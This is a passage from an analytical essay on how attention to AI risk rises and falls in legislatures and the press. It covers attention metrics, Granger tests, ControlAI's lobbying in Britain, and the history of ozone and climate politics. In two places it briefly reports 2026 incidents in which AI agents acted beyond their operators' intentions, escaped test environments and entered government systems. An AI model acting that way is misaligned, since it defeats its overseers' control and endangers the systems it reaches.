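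Baumgartner and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that all the institutions in a country face the same events, so differences between them must come from the institutions. This supports the finding that budgets change more abruptly than other series. It doesn't explain why any one series departs from the bell curve, and it helps little where the ranking of institutions is unclear.

West Virginia's 55 counties provide a useful check because they all have the same basic institutions. Workman and Thomas (2024), in *Measure Thrice, Punctuate Once*, calculated 18,834 yearly changes in the counties' spending between 2012 and 2023. Budgets changed most abruptly in some of the most prosperous counties and some of the poorest. In poor counties, spending barely moves for lack of money, then jumps when a state or federal grant arrives. These jumps probably reflect irregular funding more than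 difficulty in reaching decisions.

Values near the average hardly affect kurtosis, as Kaplaner and Steinebach point out in *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, although political scientists often describe it as a measure of how peaked a distribution is. A high figure is therefore evidence of extreme changes, not of long periods of calm. L-kurtosis is steadier but still unreliable in small samples. In their simulations, when samples of about 50 changes were drawn from a normal distribution, L-kurtosis was more than 0.05 above the normal value nearly 15 per cent of the time. A researcher using that threshold would have mistaken those samples for evidence of punctuation.

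They recommend the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Applied to attention, it is 0 if every period has the same amount of change and approaches 1 if all the change happens in a single period. A normal distribution gives about 0.41. The result is easier to explain to readers because it can be expressed in terms such as "90 per cent of the change happened in 10 per cent of the years".

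The choice between L-kurtosis and Gini makes little practical difference. When Workman and Thomas ranked the counties by each, the average county moved only three or four places. It moved 14 or 15 places when they used a third measure, which fits a theoretical curve to the whole distribution (proposed by Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues in *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change*, 2019). Anyone ranking legislatures by how abruptly they respond should therefore report more than one measure.

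Finally, many studies claim that budget changes follow a power law, a mathematical curve that also describes earthquakes. The usual evidence is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. *How to assess power law behavior using stochastic process methods* objects that other distributions can produce such a line too. This matters little for AI risk, where the practical question is whether attention moves in jumps at all.

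### The half-life of attention

Decline needs a different measure. The half-life of attention is the time it takes to fall by half. If it falls at a constant rate, any two measurements are enough to calculate it:

half-life = time between measurements × ln 2 ÷ ln(earlier attention ÷ later attention)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.69. If a parliament spends 8 per cent of its time on an issue and three years later spends 4 per cent, the parliament's attention to that issue has a half-life of three years.

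The simple formula is misleading if attention levels off well above zero, as Downs's account allows. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories on an issue at the peak, 60 two months later and 40 two months after that, before settling at 20. The simple half-life is 2.7 months for the first interval and 3.4 for the second, as if interest were starting to last longer. The excess over the final level falls from 80 to 40 to 20, so it halves every two months. Measuring the excess is better, but nobody knows the final level until attention has reached it.

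### Evidence for and against Downs's cycle

A peak followed by a fall isn't enough to confirm Downs's account, because almost any unusually high value is followed by a lower one. The series should also show attention settling above its earlier level while the problem persists. If Downs is right about why people lose interest, discussion of a solution's cost should also increase in the coverage before or during the decline.

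Attention that stayed at its peak for years, returned completely to its starting level, or declined only after the problem had eased would be evidence against the cycle. Researchers should decide in advance how long they will wait for a decline, since a defender of the theory can otherwise always reply that it hasn't started yet.

Studies of climate change coverage have found Downs's cycle in American newspapers but not in a French one. *Telling Stories about Global Climate Change* (McComas and Shanahan, 1999) examined the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1980 to 1995. Articles emphasised danger while coverage was rising and later gave more space to the economics of dealing with the problem, much as Downs would expect. *Are Issue-Cycles Culturally Constructed?* (Brossard, Shanahan and McComas, 2004) compared the *New York Times* with *Le Monde*, whose coverage did not follow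 the cycle and depended more on events and international relations. Both newspapers were covering the same climate, so the cycle probably depends partly on how American journalists tell stories, although one newspaper is limited evidence about French coverage as a whole.

Peters and Hogwood, who criticised Downs for vagueness, also tested his theory. They compared opinion polls with the creation and reorganisation of US federal agencies, and found that public interest and agency changes tended to peak in the same periods. This finding supports Downs's claim that surges of interest create institutions that remain after the interest fades, but it is less informative about why the public loses interest.

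Budget research indirectly supports a slow decline. Jones and colleagues found that governments enter new areas in sudden rushes and withdraw more gradually, perhaps because those who benefit from a programme resist cuts. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a rise from 10 to 40 is an increase of 300 per cent, while the fall back to 10 is a decrease of only 75 per cent. For hearings, laws and news, the difference between rises and falls mostly disappeared when Jones and colleagues used shares of the agenda instead of counts.

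### The congressional witness counts

Stanford HAI's counts of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI contain both a jump and a decline, with 18 witnesses in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Log changes put rises and falls on the same scale:

- **2022 to 2023:** ln(131 ÷ 18) ≈ 1.98
- **2023 to 2025:** ln(102 ÷ 131) ≈ −0.25

The rise was 628 per cent and the fall was 22 per cent. A return to 18 witnesses would be a fall of 86 per cent, but its log change would be −1.98, which exactly cancels the log change of the rise.

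If the count fell steadily, its half-life is 2 × 0.69 ÷ 0.25, or about five and a half years. A steady fall would have put the 2024 count at about 116, and if the actual count was far from that, the half-life is meaningless. The half-life also depends on the level at which attention settles. It is 4.7 years if attention settles at the 2022 level of 18 witnesses, but only 1.6 years if it settles at 80.

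The decline after 2023 may be due to chance. At about four witnesses per hearing, the witness counts correspond to roughly 33 hearings in 2023 and 25 or 26 in 2025. If hearings occurred at random at a constant rate, two years would differ by at least this much about a third of the time. The data are therefore compatible with a half-life of under two years, but also with no decline. The rise from about four or five hearings in 2022 to roughly 33 in 2023 is much too large to be chance.

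Even that rise can't be used to test punctuated equilibrium. The nine years from 2017 to 2025 give only eight yearly changes, and the kurtosis of eight numbers can't exceed 6.1, so the series would fall below the 10.2 for news whatever Congress had done. The argument from the central limit theorem is also about changes pooled across many issues. As Baumgartner and colleagues note, a single policy area may have received an exceptional shock from outside. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 was arguably such a shock, so Congress may have responded promptly to a sudden event instead of belatedly to warnings that had built up over a long time.

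Downs's cycle can't be tested yet either, because two years after the peak, nobody can know whether attention will level off, return to its old level or rise again. The September 2026 warnings could easily start another surge before the first has finished declining.

### Growth from almost nothing

New issues start from such low counts that percentage changes exaggerate their growth. One extra hearing with four witnesses would have raised the 2017 total of five witnesses by 80 per cent, but the 2023 total by 3 per cent. Stanford HAI counted one AI-related federal regulation in 2016 and 58 in 2025, a rise of 5,700 per cent. If an analyst pools such figures with those for defence or health, many of the extreme values will come from AI simply because it is new.

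Researchers often deal with extreme percentage changes by removing them. Jones and colleagues left out changes of more than 1,000 per cent when they calculated kurtosis, and Workman and Thomas dropped a 1.4 million per cent rise in one county's capital spending. Even when this is necessary, it is awkward because the test is meant to detect extremes. It is better to require a minimum count, such as ten items in both periods, or to measure changes in percentage points of the whole agenda. An issue that goes from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent of hearings has grown by 600 per cent but gained only 0.6 percentage points. Log changes treat rises and falls equally, but they don't solve the problem of small counts and are undefined when a count is zero.

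### What monthly data on many issues would add

Monthly counts for 20 issues over ten years would give 2,380 changes instead of eight, so an analyst could compare AI's jumps with those of other issues. If one issue in ten had a yearly log change of 1.98 during the decade, the rise in 2023 would look fairly ordinary. If no other issue came close, averages from other issues would be a poor guide to future attention to AI.

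Monthly figures can show whether attention jumped in the weeks after an event or had already been climbing, which an annual total hides. Researchers could also use the data to estimate a separate half-life for each surge and to test whether attention to AI fell when another issue rose, as Hilgartner and Bosk's account predicts.

Monthly data suit news coverage better than hearings. Congress holds few hearings in August, so a simple month-to-month comparison would show a sharp drop every summer and a sharp rise every autumn. Most months would also have only a handful of AI hearings. Comparing each quarter's share with the same quarter a year earlier would avoid most of these problems. In news coverage, neighbouring months tend to resemble each other because stories continue from one month to the next, so 2,380 monthly changes contain less information than the same number of independent ones.

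With more frequent data, researchers can date the start of a decline, but they still have to wait for it to end. If the number of witnesses has a half-life of five and a half years, it won't fall to half its 2023 level until 2028 or 2029, and the lasting level that Downs predicted would become visible only some years later.

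## Finding out who moves whom

When several groups start paying attention to a risk at about the same time, the dates rarely show which of them persuaded the others. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each reported that AI agents had done things their operators never intended. On 7 September, Britain's minister for AI told Parliament about the incidents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The next day a Labour MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, and on 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister in support of it. This sequence doesn't establish that the minister prompted the bill or that the bill prompted the letter, because bills take weeks to prepare and all of these people could have been reacting to the same incidents. Warnings by AI company staff that month may also have influenced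 them.

Groups also react at different speeds. A newspaper can report an accident within hours, while a committee may need two months to arrange a hearing. Coverage will then precede hearings after every accident, even if the committee would have held them without it. Sometimes coverage even rises before the event that caused it, as when journalists preview a debate that Parliament has already scheduled.

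### Granger tests

The usual statistical tool for this problem is vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each group's attention from its own recent past and the recent past of the others. With weekly counts of speeches and news articles, one of the equations might be

speeches this week = constant + a₁ × speeches last week + a₂ × speeches two weeks ago + b₁ × articles last week + b₂ × articles two weeks ago + error

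A second equation predicts articles in the same way. Analysts first check both series for trends, because two growing series will seem related even if they aren't.

A Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, compares this equation with a shorter one that leaves out the articles. If past articles improve the prediction by more than chance would, articles "Granger-cause" speeches. The test statistic is

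F = [(E₁ − E₂) ÷ article terms] ÷ [E₂ ÷ (weeks − coefficients)]

where E₁ is the sum of squared prediction errors without the articles and E₂ is the sum with them. Three years of data give 154 usable weeks, since the first two have no complete past. If adding the two article terms cuts the squared errors from 1,000 to 940, F is (60 ÷ 2) ÷ (940 ÷ 149), or about 4.8. An improvement this large would occur by chance about once in a hundred times.

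Despite its name, the test measures only whether one series helps to forecast another. In the example of the slow committee, articles would pass the test easily. Adding more groups to the model helps, but the model still can't adjust for an event missing from the data. Weekly counts will also hide which group moved first if the press and legislators respond to each other within a day.

### Who led whom on AI

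Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, applied these methods to American discussion of AI from 2017 to 2019. The data were 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to identify messages about innovation and the economy, about ethics, and about competition with other countries.

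Schiff first compared the groups two at a time within the same week. The table shows the percentage increase in one group's messages in weeks when another group was unusually active (one standard deviation above normal). Asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant.

| Subject | Public to Congress | Press to Congress | Congress to public |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 22.4 | 13.1 | 2.4 |
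| Innovation | 20.2 | 18.0 | 1.7 |
| Ethics | 13.1* | 13.6* | 2.8* |
| Competition | 3.7* | 3.7* | 1.4* |

The contrast between 22.4 and 2.4 per cent is weaker evidence that the public leads than it appears, because it partly reflects the different sizes of the two counts. A simple correlation is equally strong in both directions, but members of Congress sent only a handful of AI tweets a week, and small counts fluctuate far more, relative to their average, than the public's 31,000. The two results were about equally significant (p = 0.003 and 0.002). The 22.4 per cent also rests on a baseline of 6.66 congressional tweets a week, whereas 1,477 tweets in three years come to about 9.5 a week. Against that average, the increase would be 16 per cent.

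The VAR is better evidence of direction because it uses data from the two preceding weeks. Public attention explained 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI in this model, while Congress had no comparable influence on the public. The influence of the *New York Times* on Congress was borderline. As in the same-week comparisons, the public led on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition.

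Schiff thought the public might have a special influence on ethics, since so many official documents call for public participation there, but found no sign of one. That conclusion is sound, but the further claim that the public influences Congress *only* on economic matters is weaker. Congress sent about two ethics tweets a week, too few to detect a moderate effect, and the difference between the estimates for innovation and ethics could easily be due to chance. Even so, ethics quickly grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half.

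Schiff is cautious about claiming causation and notes that the models leave out focusing events and elections. The "public" in the study is people who used #AI, who are hardly representative of voters, and a tweet takes a legislator almost no effort. Schiff cites an earlier study of 100 policy topics, which found that the general public did not lead Congress, although more attentive groups had a modest influence. AI may be an exception, or the two studies may differ because they defined the public differently.

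The public may do little to bring catastrophic AI risk to legislators' attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that years of prominent warnings have not mobilised people. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the best-known open letters, and searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They were looking for messages that would mobilise the public. A message that fails to do so could still persuade a legislator who hears it from an expert.

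In Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues concluded that academics, not politicians, were leading the debate on AI. They searched a newspaper archive for opinion pieces from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 318, of which 74 were really about AI. Academics wrote more than twice as many of the 74 as politicians did. Companies wrote 15, non-governmental organisations 10, and people with both company and academic posts 4. From 2022, writers emphasised short-term risks more.

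These counts show who was writing, but not who influenced whom. To find out whether academics influenced politicians, researchers would need a matching series from the Swedish parliament and would have to check whether changes in it followed changes in the opinion pages. The counts also depend on newspaper editors, who choose what to print and may prefer professors on technical subjects. Bruinsma and colleagues cite older Swedish evidence that influence ran the other way, from politicians to the public. Sören Holmberg found that voters followed the parties' representatives on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s.

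When the same outside event may have raised both media and congressional attention, researchers can include it in their analysis. In *Explaining Media and Congressional Attention to Global Climate Change, 1969–2005*, Xinsheng Liu, Eric Lindquist and Arnold Vedlitz (2011) included indicators of the problem's severity and major events, along with the influence of the media and Congress on each other. They found that these indicators and events helped explain attention in both places. Without them, researchers could easily attribute to the press a rise in attention that began elsewhere, particularly around 1988, when climate change reached the American agenda. A similar model for AI would need a dated list of model releases, incidents and public warnings, compiled from company and government records instead of news reports.

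### Changing the news at random

Even a good list of events will miss some. An experiment avoids this problem because researchers randomize when the coverage appears. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to let them choose publication dates. In each trial, a few outlets prepared stories on a subject within an agreed policy area, such as immigration. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news in that area, then randomly chose one for publication and used the other as the comparison.

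Over the week of publication, the stories produced about 13,166 additional Twitter posts on the broad policy area, equal to 62.7 per cent of a normal day's discussion. Averaged over the week, that is a rise of about 9 per cent, which is large for a few small outlets. Because the week was chosen at random, outside events can't explain the average difference.

The experiment showed that news moves public discussion, but it didn't measure whether legislators responded. Their response would probably be harder to detect, because a week is short by parliamentary standards and most members say nothing about any given subject in most weeks. The researchers also avoided weeks with big news, so a story about AI risk published during a war might have a much smaller effect.

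Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) looked more directly at government action in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*. They studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002, American television news coverage of them, and whether the US government sent relief. Severe disasters attract both coverage and aid, so to separate the effect of coverage, Eisensee and Strömberg used differences in how much other news was competing for airtime. The Olympics don't make an earthquake abroad less deadly, but they make it less likely to appear on the evening news. If it is also less likely to get relief, the missing coverage is a plausible reason.

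Economists call the competing news an instrument. In the simplest case, the calculation is

effect of coverage = change in relief due to the Olympics ÷ change in coverage due to the Olympics

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of disasters get coverage at ordinary times and 5 per cent during the Olympics, while the share receiving relief falls from 20 to 19 per cent. Coverage then raises the chance of relief by 20 percentage points, which is the one-point fall in relief divided by the five-point fall in coverage. This applies only to disasters whose coverage depended on what else was happening, and not to the largest, which would have led the news anyway.

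Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster on the busiest news days needed six times as many as one on the quietest. The method assumes that competing news affects relief only through coverage, an assumption that would fail if, for example, officials were watching the Olympics instead of working. The study also concerns a decision that an agency can make within days. A law on AI takes much longer, so a lost day of coverage probably matters less.

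Researchers could try the same approach with AI incidents by comparing those that coincided with unrelated major news with those that did not. But companies often decide when to disclose an incident and may choose busy news days for embarrassing ones, in which case the incidents disclosed on those days would differ from the rest. A fair test would include only events whose timing the companies don't control, such as court rulings, and there may be too few of those.

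### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

Lobbying is a more direct way to influence legislators. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024. It offers each one a briefing, then asks them to sign a short statement. The statement cites scientists and company leaders who have warned of extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

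The fullest assessment is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff among its founders and members. ControlAI commented on the draft, and much of the data came from its own reports and staff. The post discloses this conflict of interest and recommends giving the campaign more money.

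By 5 May 2026, after sixteen months, 125 parliamentarians had signed. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff did the work. Among politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, about 48.5 per cent signed.

That rate is high, but it covers only people who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to the message than those who never replied. At 48.5 per cent, the campaign's 160 or so meetings would yield about 78 signatures, so many of the other signatories presumably signed without a meeting. The post's estimate that 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians signed seems too high. It implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the size of the two Westminster houses, but it also counts signatories from the devolved legislatures.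 Counting only the 93 Westminster signatories gives 6.6 per cent.

The post compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns and ranks its recruitment speed at or near the top. Because some of the campaigns recruited only MPs, the last column of this table converts the post's figures into MPs recruited per year.

| Campaign | What people agreed to | Signed up | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on superintelligence | 125 parliamentarians in 16 months | About 35 |
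| Zero Hour | Climate and Nature Bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers in 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs in 12 months | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Motion for a climate law | 412 MPs in 3.5 years | 118 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Letters against net zero policies | About 50 MPs in 3 years | 17 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Broad environmental principles | 130 MPs at its peak, after 15 years | 9 |
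| Results UK | Membership of parliamentary groups | 375 parliamentarians in 40 years | At most 9 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Pledge for local councillors | 1,152 councillors in 2 months | None |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Pledge for voters | 223,737 voters in 12 months | None |

On this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs about as fast as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge or the Big Ask. Its lead over Zero Hour comes from peers and devolved legislators. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ControlAI, because extinction from AI was an unfamiliar subject in 2024, while the other campaigns took up well-known causes. Signing a parliamentary motion, as the Big Ask requested, also commits an MP to very little. But a young campaign can approach the most sympathetic people first, so ControlAI's early rate may not last.

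None of these comparisons shows how many politicians would have become concerned without ControlAI. AI became more capable and prominent throughout the sixteen months, and some signatories may have formed their views from the news. If a politician signs soon after a briefing, that is fairly good evidence that the briefing led to the signature, but weaker evidence that it caused the concern.

A signature also isn't attention in the sense used for speeches and hearings, because it takes up none of Parliament's limited time. A peer can sign and never raise the subject again. A signature doesn't predict a vote very well either. Party managers seldom mind an MP signing a general statement, but they may punish a vote against the government, and someone can support binding regulation without supporting a particular bill. Analysts can best use signatures as a list of members who might act, then check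 that list against the official record.

### From signatures to Parliament

The number of signatories grew quickly in 2025, then seems to have levelled off. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reported more than 100 after a *Guardian* investigation in December 2025. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, still gave "more than 125" in July 2026, nearly three months after the count of 125, and ControlAI's web page *Superintelligent AI* gave the same figure in August. The rounded figure may hide some growth, or the campaign may have moved its effort from signatures to legislation.

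According to lgonza, the House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk since the campaign began. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records an oral question there in January.

In March 2026, Sobel proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the organisation's work with Sobel on the amendment, NC12, which 11 MPs co-sponsored. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) still listed it as not considered on 3 June. The Commons completed its work on the bill on 16 June, and NC12 is not among the three amendments that Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists as voted on by MPs.

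Sobel's bill in September went further. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It would ban the development of superintelligent AI, restrict work leading towards it, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Sobel introduced it under a procedure that gives a backbench MP ten minutes to make the case for a new law. Such bills very rarely pass without government support, and the government declined to back this one. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were still exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

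The letter of 11 September asked the prime minister to back the bill and pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and that the bill's second reading was due on 13 November. Supporting a ban is a bigger commitment than signing the original statement. Some of the 93 at Westminster who had signed the statement by May evidently did not sign the letter, even if all the letter's signatories came from that group.

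On 18 November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, a report on AI safety. It lists ten gaps in British safeguards, one of them under the heading "Power to stop". This resembles what NC12 proposed eight months earlier, but the campaign may not have influenced it. The report's summary refers to AI agents that had recently escaped from test environments and entered government systems, and those incidents alone might well have led the committee to the same idea.

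### Industry's access to ministers

Organisations other than ControlAI were also trying to influence the British government. From official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry. The department's figures are not quite consistent, since 314 industry meetings to 28 others would be about 11 to 1, but the imbalance is large either way.

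ControlAI chose to focus on backbench MPs and peers, which explains part of the gap. The comparison still matters because ministers control most of the Commons timetable and can draft laws with a realistic chance of passing. A campaign could persuade a hundred backbenchers without changing the government's position, as happened with the ban.

Meetings are no better proof of influence than signatures. Ministers who already want AI investment will invite AI companies, so access may result from the policy as well as cause it. The disclosures also leave out informal conversations and meetings with special advisers, and many of the disclosed meetings may have concerned data centres or public contracts, with no discussion of risk. To connect access with policy, a researcher would have to compare what companies asked for with successive drafts of a specific proposal.

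### A trial with legislators

The best design for AI risk would randomise which legislators hear about it, and when. Researchers would list the backbenchers in several parliaments who had never raised catastrophic AI risk, and match them by party and interest in technology. Within each matched set, a random draw would decide who was offered a briefing immediately and who was offered one six months later. Incidents, company announcements and news coverage would reach both groups alike, so they couldn't explain a consistent difference between the two groups.

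The outcome should be whether each member raised catastrophic AI risk in a debate, hearing or oral question during the six months, as judged by coders who don't know which group the member was in. The analysis has to include everyone who received an offer, even those who refused. Otherwise it would compare willing listeners with a mix of willing and unwilling ones.

Such a trial needs many legislators. If 5 per cent would raise the subject without a briefing and 15 per cent would after accepting one, about 140 members in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If only half accepted, the rate among those offered a briefing would be 10 per cent, and each group would need about 430. The total of about 860 is more than the membership of the House of Commons, but a trial across several countries could include that many. Only about 215 of them would be briefed, and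 ControlAI has already briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany.

Members talk to each other, so some of the effect would spread to those still waiting for a briefing and make the briefings look less effective than they were. The briefings could also look more effective than they were if briefed members took speaking slots that others would have used for the same subject. The two groups would then differ even though the parliament's total attention had not changed. Researchers should therefore also track the share of all words spoken in parliament that are about catastrophic risk.

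The same trial could test other ways of reaching legislators. One group could get emails from constituents, and another could have a story run in their local newspapers on a random date, with the editors' agreement, as in the experiment by King, Schneer and White. Each added group would need a few hundred more legislators, so it makes sense to start with briefings.

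## How earlier neglected risks reached the agenda

Until someone runs a trial like that, the main evidence on how neglected risks reach an agenda is historical. Scientists warned about ozone depletion, climate change, asteroid impacts, recombinant DNA and pandemics before these risks got much attention from politicians. All five eventually got it, but only some of them after a disaster.

### Why some disasters change agendas

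The political scientist Thomas Birkland has done the most systematic work on focusing events. His *After Disaster* compares the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls a disaster a *potential* focusing event because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will attract. To qualify, an event must be sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of harm, affect a definable place or group, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time.

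*The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland, 2005), a set of lecture slides, presents a model in which attention after a disaster depends on media coverage, deaths and damage, the area affected, how many groups join the discussion, and their attitudes to existing policy. The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. When witnesses in Congress discussed earthquakes in general, their main subject was the national programme for reducing earthquake damage, whereas for hurricanes it was disaster relief, whether or not they were discussing a particular storm.

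Congress created the earthquake programme in 1977 but had no equivalent for wind damage until 2004. Birkland's explanation rests on five differences:

| | Earthquakes | Hurricanes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | A large profession that lobbied for a national programme | A small profession with little influence |
| Warning | None, so people feel more dread and have more reason to prepare | Days, so people can evacuate |
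| Location | Several large ones in one place | Few, and scattered |
| Ability to apply lessons | High | Lower |
| Main remedy | Engineering | Unpopular limits on where people can build |

Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992, was the exception. It exposed shoddy construction and badly enforced building codes, and Florida changed its laws.

Birkland also links Californian and federal laws to particular earthquakes. Some of the links are convincing, such as the law on school buildings that followed the Long Beach earthquake within the year. Others are weaker, because almost any safety law in a state with frequent earthquakes will follow one of them. Birkland traces the 1977 programme partly to an Alaskan earthquake 13 years earlier, though the long delay does fit Birkland's view that experts kept the issue alive between disasters.

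*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, adds that a single event seldom opens a policy window and that attention often produces no change in policy. School shootings repeatedly fill the American agenda without changing much law, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act a year later.

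An event can also draw attention away from other risks. According to the Scholars Strategy Network page *Thomas A. Birkland*, a study Birkland co-wrote found that the focus on homeland security after the September 2001 attacks reduced attention to natural hazards. The study attributed the weakness in disaster management that Hurricane Katrina revealed in 2005 more to this shift than to federalism.

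### Ozone depletion, 1974 to 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them down and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. Ozone shields living things from ultraviolet light, so a loss would mean more skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss. But the ozone layer was already familiar in Washington from the debate over supersonic airliners a few years earlier, as *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* explains.

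The warning alone started a political response. Within about a year, according to Physics Today's *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* (1975), legislators had held hearings and introduced bills, environmentalists had called for a ban, and the industry had defended its products and asked for more research. Institutions reacted differently, according to the dates in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Oregon banned CFC spray cans in June 1975, while a federal task force put off its decision until the National Academy of Sciences reported. In September 1976 the Academy supported the theory but advised waiting before regulating. Two federal agencies proposed a phase-out the next month anyway, and the ban on most CFC sprays began in October 1978.

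Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up, but the ban did not solve the problem. Nangle (1989) reports in *Stratospheric Ozone* that world production of the two main CFCs peaked in 1974 at over 700 million kilograms, declined as aerosol use fell, and was nearly back at the peak by 1986.

*Good press, bad press* (Howland, 2006) describes the second surge. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had been thinning every October since about 1976. American satellites had missed it because their software discarded such low readings as errors. The main American industry group accepted international regulation in 1986, and the manufacturer DuPont backed global limits that October. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve CFC production by 1998.

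*The ozone story* credits the discovery of the ozone hole with ending the stalemate between scientists and industry. That is probably right about the timing, but negotiations had begun in the early 1980s, and governments had signed a framework treaty in Vienna two months before the discovery was published. They also agreed to the Montreal cuts before the evidence on the cause was complete. In 1987, a research plane flew into the hole and found high levels of a chlorine compound where ozone was low, and an expert panel confirmed the role of CFCs in 1988.

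Governments also had no settled figure for the stakes. In November 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned of 40 million extra skin cancers in the United States over 88 years. In an assessment the following year, which Nangle cites, the EPA put the number at nearly 154 million by 2075 if nobody controlled CFCs. The two estimates may have covered different populations, but governments agreed on a treaty despite the size of the difference and the uncertainty behind it.

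The Montreal Protocol's members still meet every year and regularly review the science. In 1990 and 1992 they replaced the original 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out. Opposition later returned, and the American Institute of Physics described a House hearing in September 1995 that gave equal time to opponents of the CFC ban. By then the treaty was in force, so critics needed a majority to undo it.

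### Climate change and the summer of 1988

Scientists had measured the rise of carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling the concentration would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Congress had held several hearings on the subject by November 1987, when the NASA scientist James Hansen testified to the Senate's energy committee with little public effect. On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, Hansen told the same committee that he was 99 per cent sure the recent warming was not natural variation, and his testimony became front-page news.

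Hansen's message was stronger the second time, so comparing the two occasions doesn't isolate the drought's effect. Even so, *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (Ungar, 1992) makes a good case that the weather mattered more than the science. Ungar argues that claims about global warming attracted little public attention until the drought frightened people, and that attention declined as the fear faded.

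The issue quickly spread to other venues. Resources' *Negotiating agreements on global change* lists a conference in Toronto in 1988, meetings of heads of state in The Hague and Paris in 1989, and the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

The best available figures on changes in public opinion come from a study by Craig Trumbo, which the National Association of Science Writers' *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming* summarises. Awareness of global warming rose from 40 per cent in 1987 to 86 per cent a few years later. In 1989 many more people were extremely concerned than moderately concerned, but by 1993 the two groups were equally large. The share who called it the most important environmental problem was usually between 5 and 9 per cent and peaked at 12 per cent in November 1989, when media attention was also high. People therefore remained aware of the problem after their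 concern had eased, much as Downs's cycle would predict.

The surge led to the IPCC and, in 1992, a United Nations climate convention, but not to a binding American limit on emissions. The Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy. Howland compared the arguments in over 1,000 American news stories about ozone and climate. Ozone coverage tracked the ozone treaty's success, while climate coverage remained a dispute in which uncertainty kept weakening the case for action. Howland blames industry lobbying, reporters' attempts at balance, and scientists who could not or would not put their findings in context.

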